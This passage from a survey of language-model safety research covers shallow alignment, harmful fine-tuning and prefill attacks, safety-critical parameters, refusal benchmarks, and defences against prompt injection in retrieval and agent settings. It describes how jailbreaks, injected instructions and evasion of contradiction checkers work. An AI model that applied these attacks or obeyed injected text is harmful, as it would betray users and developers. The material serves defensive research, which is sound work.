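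Deeper alignment does not always need recovery examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) ordered pairs of safe and unsafe replies from easy to hard and, between stages, updated the model used as the point of comparison. Averaged over three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, this lowered the success rate of five jailbreaks by 16.5 percentage points compared with standard training. The effect reached past the first few tokens even though Kumar and colleagues kept a standard training formula, which is in some tension with Young's claim that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment. One possible explanation is that the opening of a reply determines less in practice than it does in Young's proof.

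### Holding the first tokens in place

Recovery training happens before release. For a company that sells fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues designed a different training objective that lets a customer change a model while restraining changes to its opening tokens:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right].$$

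Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta_t$ sets how strong the restraint is at position $t$. The formula is easier to understand through its effect on each update. The new objective multiplies the push that ordinary fine-tuning gives each token by a weight,

$$w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

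The two models start out identical, so $\Delta_t = 0$ and the weight is 1. As the new model makes the customer's token more likely, $\Delta_t$ becomes negative and the weight falls. At $\Delta_t = -2$, the token is about 7.4 times as likely as it was in the aligned model. If $\beta_t = 2$, the weight is then $2\sigma(-4)$, or about 0.04, and training at that position has nearly stopped. A harmful opening token that began with a probability of 0.001 would have reached only about 0.0074 by then. If $\beta_t = 0.1$, the weight is still $2\sigma(-0.2)$, or about 0.90, and training continues almost as usual.

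The team used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary objective. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%.

Honest customers lost little on most tasks. The largest loss was on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, where Llama's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 37.4% instead of 41.7%, about three-quarters of the full improvement. Gemma showed no loss on the same problems.

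Varying the restraint gave the clearest support for the theory. Harmful fine-tuning succeeded 86.2% of the time with the weak setting at every position and 0.5% of the time with the strong setting at every position, but the strong setting also reduced accuracy on GSM8k to 2.1%. Restraining five tokens gave most of the safety without ruining the model.

The 4.6% figure also depended on taking small steps at the start of training. The weight is 1 at first, so a few large steps can do the damage before the restraint takes effect. Without the small early steps, the rate was 29.1%. Small early steps with the ordinary objective did not protect against harmful examples (89.4%), so both parts were needed. For Samsum, however, the small early steps accounted for essentially all of the benefit.

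Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *No, of course I can!* that harmful fine-tuning can also act beyond the first few tokens, where defences that protect only the opening help little. The constrained objective is therefore one layer of protection for a fine-tuning service, and it does not protect an open-weight model. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also restrains selected tokens, but chooses them by comparing the probabilities that the aligned and base models assign, instead of by position.

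### A small share of the parameters

A few months before the work on shallow alignment, the group had looked for the source of refusals inside the model. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) ranked the parameters of Llama-2 chat models by their importance to refusals and, separately, to ordinary tasks. They then identified the parameters that mattered for refusals but little for those tasks.

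These made up about 3% of the parameters. Removing them raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while the model kept most of its general ability. A second analysis split each matrix of parameters into simpler components, called ranks, and found that about 2.5% of them were critical to safety. Simply removing the parameters most important to refusals also made the model unsafe, but it made the model much worse at other tasks too, because refusing a request depends partly on understanding it.

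Freezing the critical parameters during fine-tuning mostly failed as a defence. After the 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, attacks succeeded 94% of the time with nothing frozen and 89% with about two-thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old safety mechanism. Their tests covered only Llama-2 chat models and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which is cruder than having a judge read the answer.

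A model uses the same parameters to produce every token of a reply, so a small set of them could in principle control a whole refusal, not just its first few tokens. Still, the finding that safety is confined to few parameters fits with the finding that it is confined to few tokens, since choosing a different opening is a small change in behaviour and might need only a small change in the model. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the opening words strongly affect what follows, and they made one version of their safety data from those words alone.

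The connection may also explain why freezing failed where the constrained objective worked. Freezing protects particular parameters, but fine-tuning can still change a response's first words by altering others. The constrained objective limits how much those words can change, whichever parameters are altered. Neither study tested this explanation directly. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) note in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that explanations of fragile alignment still tend to focus on either the geometry of training updates or shifts in a model's outputs.

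### Whether newer models have the same weakness

The original experiments used 7-billion-parameter models that are now old, but newer models show the same pattern. Bach and colleagues found the same early peak in KL divergence in Llama 3 models. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models released up to December 2025 and found that supplying the start of a reply multiplied the attack success rate by 3.4 on average, and raised it from 0.6% to 96.5% for one model. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that every major open-weight model they tested was vulnerable to this attack, although some reasoning models resisted the more generic attempts.

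Reasoning seems to help, since the three safest models in the comparison by Li and colleagues were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. But when Zhang and colleagues supplied passages from real harmful answers, gpt-oss's refusals collapsed too. Claude Sonnet 4, which they considered strongly aligned at depth, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens.

Some newer defences move the decision to refuse away from the first words of the answer. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before it answers. The effect of safety training is then spread over that assessment and peaks near the decision, rather than being concentrated in the first words. Zhang and colleagues leave the model's parameters unchanged and interrupt it at intervals while it writes so that it judges its answer again. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal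 state at those moments stopped nearly all the harmful continuations in their tests, even after thousands of tokens.

A company that runs its own model can also stop users from writing the start of a reply. Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept an opening written by the user, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from the software company Agno that gives no reason for the change. This restriction removes the most direct way past a refusal, however shallow the model's alignment is, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot impose it.

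## Measuring refusals and protecting systems that read untrusted text

Most of the language-model results above depend on counting refusals, so they are affected by which requests a test contains and how researchers decide that a reply is a refusal. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), including Mittal, Henderson and Danqi Chen, examined ten earlier test sets and built a replacement, *SORRY-Bench*.

### A more balanced test of refusals

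The earlier sets covered some topics far more heavily than others. Requests about self-harm were about a third as common as requests about fraud, and several sets, including the group's own HEx-PHI, grouped very different crimes under broad labels such as "illegal activity". SORRY-Bench has ten requests on each of 44 topics, 440 in total. A developer who is happy to let a model give legal advice can ignore the score for that topic.

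Most earlier sets were also built with little regard for wording. Every request in one popular set was phrased as a command. Xie and colleagues rewrote each of their requests in 20 ways, for example as a question, with spelling mistakes or in another language, which added 8,800 requests.

The other fault they found was in the judging. Researchers often asked a large model such as GPT-4 whether each reply was a refusal. This was slow, and it was hard to repeat because companies keep updating their models. Six of the authors labelled 7,040 replies by hand, used 2,640 of the labels to train small models as judges, and kept the rest to test them. They measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa,

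$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the judge and the people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters because about 70% of the replies were refusals. A judge that always answered "refusal" would be right 70% of the time and have a kappa of zero.

The judge they chose, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, had a kappa of 0.81, and GPT-4o had 0.79. If both found refusals about as often as the people did, these scores correspond to roughly 92% and 91% raw agreement, so the two were about equally accurate. The Mistral model's main advantage was speed, since each run of the test took about 11 seconds instead of 260. Searching for stock refusal phrases, as the group had done in its study of safety-critical parameters, scored only 0.37. But the training and test labels covered replies to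 the same 440 requests, so the scores are weaker evidence of how well the judge would handle new requests.

In 2024 the team ran the test on 56 models, all since replaced by newer ones. Gemini 1.5 and Claude 2 fulfilled fewer than 10% of the requests, GPT-4o fulfilled 30%, and eight models, several of them from Mistral, fulfilled more than half. The rate for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model rose from 12% in Llama 2 to 35% in Llama 3.

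A higher rate is not always a failure. GPT-4o answered most requests for advice about adult content, which earlier GPT models had usually refused, but OpenAI had published a policy permitting such discussion. A low rate can also be misleading, because the test counts a nonsensical reply as a refusal. Some weaker models seemed safer in less common languages mostly because they failed to understand the requests. Gemma-7b understood them better, and the share it fulfilled was over 50 percentage points higher in those languages than in English.

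SORRY-Bench contains only requests that a developer might want a model to refuse, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Its scores are best read alongside those from OR-Bench, a separate test that measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

The test is also weak evidence of how a model would hold up against a determined attacker, who will keep trying new approaches instead of stopping at 20 fixed rewordings. In July, the research non-profit FAR.AI (2026) reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it had found no reusable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that finding one would cost over $14,000, whereas Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300.

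FAR.AI built its attacks by automatically recombining parts of known jailbreaks. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025), a paper from Mittal's group, applies a similar idea to defence. The group investigates whether new jailbreaks mostly recombine old elements, and trains models on those elements instead of on complete attacks. If they do, a developer can prepare for jailbreaks that nobody has published yet. The method would presumably help least against a jailbreak whose central trick is new.

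### Marking the source of each token

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads as data, such as a web page. A model asked to summarise the page may follow the hidden instructions instead. The user may be honest, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker.

*Instructional Segment Embedding*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), traces part of the problem to how a model represents its input. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and also uses the token's position. Neither the vector nor the position indicates whether the token came from the developer, the user or a stranger's web page. Developers usually put special markers between these parts, but then only a few tokens carry that information. The markers' effect may weaken over a long document, and an attacker may be able to imitate them.

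Wu and colleagues instead label every token. Their model learns four extra vectors, one each for system instructions, user instructions, outside data and the model's own output. If $x_m$ is the token at position $m$ and $h_m$ is its source, the model receives

$$e_m = E^{\text{Tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{Seg}}[h_m],$$

the usual vector for the token plus the vector for its source. Fine-tuning then teaches the model how to treat each source. The same word therefore looks different to the model in a user's request and on a web page.

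The team tested the method on Llama-2-13B by injecting instructions to output a particular word. The table gives the percentage of attempts that the model resisted.

| Training and test | Ordinary text labels | Special markers | Segment embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, average of four attacks | 50.8 | 50.6 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary training, most effective attack | 4.8 | 7.2 | 40.4 |
| Training on attacks, average of four altered attacks | 80.5 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
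| Training on attacks, most effective altered attack | 64.9 | 67.8 | 76.4 |

The model's general ability hardly changed. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 72.1% after ordinary training and 72.8% with text labels. The team also tested three versions of Llama-3-8B for over-refusal on 691 harmless prompts. With the new method, one version answered about 10 percentage points more of them, and the other two answered slightly fewer.

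The extra vectors add almost nothing to a model's size, but the developer has to retrain the model, and every application has to label its text correctly. The labels also don't prevent the model from obeying an instruction marked as data, which is why the most effective attack still succeeded about 60% of the time after ordinary training. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives limited protection against attacks adapted to the model. They tested only single exchanges, on models of 8 and 13 billion parameters.

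### Finding the documents that agree

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers a question using documents fetched when the question is asked. AI search tools work this way, so anyone who can get a page into the search results can try to influence the answer. To defend against this, *ReliabilityRAG*, by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), uses the content of the other documents and each document's search ranking, both of which are hard for an attacker to control.

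The system first has the language model answer the question once for each document, using only that document, and discards documents that don't help. A smaller model then compares every pair of answers and flags contradictions. Next, the system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. Finally, the language model answers the question again using only that set.

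Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the search returns five documents. The first four give 1937. An attacker controls the fifth, which makes the model answer 1951. The checker finds that the fifth answer contradicts the other four, so the largest consistent set is {1, 2, 3, 4} and the final answer is 1937.

The checker may also report a contradiction where there is none. If it wrongly flags documents 1 and 4 as contradictory, there are two largest sets, {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. The system picks {1, 2, 3} because it contains the top-ranked document. This drops document 4, which is honest, but still excludes the corrupted one.

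Now suppose the checker makes no false alarms but misses each real contradiction with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The corrupted document gets in only if the checker misses all four contradictions, which has probability $0.2^4 = 0.0016$, or one in 625. If the corrupted document were ranked first, missing any three would be enough, because it would then win the tie. The probability would be

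$$0.2^4 + 4 \times 0.2^3 \times 0.8 = 0.0272,$$

or about one in 37. An attacker therefore gains a lot by reaching the top of the results, which is also the hardest place to reach.

Shen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the checker is perfect and attackers control fewer than half of the documents, the system selects exactly the honest ones. If the checker makes some errors and attackers control at most a fifth of the documents, the chance of selecting a corrupted one shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof requires a false-alarm rate below about 6% with eight honest documents, and lower still with more. In simulations with 5% false alarms, the system rarely selected corrupted documents until there were about three among 10, or seven among 20.

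The proof's weak point is its assumption that the checker's errors are independent. Honest documents tend to lead to similar answers, so wording that makes the checker miss a contradiction with one answer may make it miss the contradiction with all of them. In the bridge example, the chance of failure could then be closer to one in five than to one in 625.

The main baseline was RobustRAG, an earlier defence by Chong Xiang, Mittal and others, which combines answers by finding keywords they share. The table gives results with GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, one of which contains an injected instruction. The first three columns show accuracy on factual questions, and the last three show a quality score out of 100 for short biographies.

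| System | Questions, no attack | Top document corrupted | Tenth corrupted | Biographies, no attack | Top document corrupted | Tenth corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

On factual questions, the new system does modestly better under attack. Its larger benefit is that it barely reduces answer quality when there is no attack, particularly in longer answers, where keyword voting discards most of the content. However, with Mistral-7B and ten documents, the median time for an answer rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

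Checking every possible set of documents is impractical when there are many documents. For 50 documents, the system draws 20 small samples that favour highly ranked documents, answers the question from each sample, and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. The team also designed an attack to evade this version's contradiction checker. When the corrupted document was ranked first, it got through for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary injection. Accuracy did not fall, because the text that evaded the checker was less effective at misleading the language model. When the corrupted document was ranked last, it got through less than 1% of the time with either attack.

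Real search results may be less favourable than the theory assumes. Depending on the question set, only 19% to 31% of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer word for word. Ten results might therefore include two or three useful documents, and one corrupted document would exceed the one-fifth limit. The method also assumes that honest sources agree, so it may discard a legitimate minority view on a disputed question. An injected instruction that adds an advertisement without contradicting the other answers could also pass the check.

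### When longer reasoning helps

Both of these defences require changes to a model or to the system around it. A simpler option is to let the model reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had found that more reasoning made a variety of attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini less successful, in many cases bringing their success rate close to zero. They also noted important exceptions.

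Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the claim on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 100 to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. The claim largely held when they judged only the final answer. The share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success rate in protecting secrets in its system prompt from about 60% to 80%.

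Longer reasoning did not help with harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of those in SORRY-Bench however long it reasoned. Longer reasoning may have helped in the injection tests because the prompts included an explicit rule to ignore instructions in the data, which the model had more opportunity to apply. It is often less clear whether a request is harmful, and more reasoning may not settle that.

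The results reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself, which some developers show to users. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, the probability of a leak somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

$$1 - (1-p)^L.$$

With $p = 0.0001$, this is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. The real risk may vary from token to token, but in the measurements it also rose with length. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of reasoning free of the injected content fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer.

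The harm from unsafe text in a model's visible reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a secret or dangerous instructions can take them from the reasoning, even if the final answer leaves them out. In prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the final answer, so a lapse in the reasoning alone may do no harm.

Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem, because some models can use outside tools while they reason. In a simulation, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls every time with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. The models had no real tools, so the simulation shows a possible risk but doesn't measure how common it is in commercial products. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public competition, participants extracted it from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

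Later work qualifies OpenAI's claim. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that training on attacked data increases that benefit. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tested newer models and found that more reasoning usually improved resistance to prompt injection, most clearly in Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5.4 models. The pattern was less regular in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, where a small amount of reasoning was worse than none.

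The risks are greater for agents, which act on what they read and may carry information from one task to the next. The group's 2025 work found that attackers can mislead agents through corrupted memories and shared conversations. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, found that no defence it tested was highly trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time.
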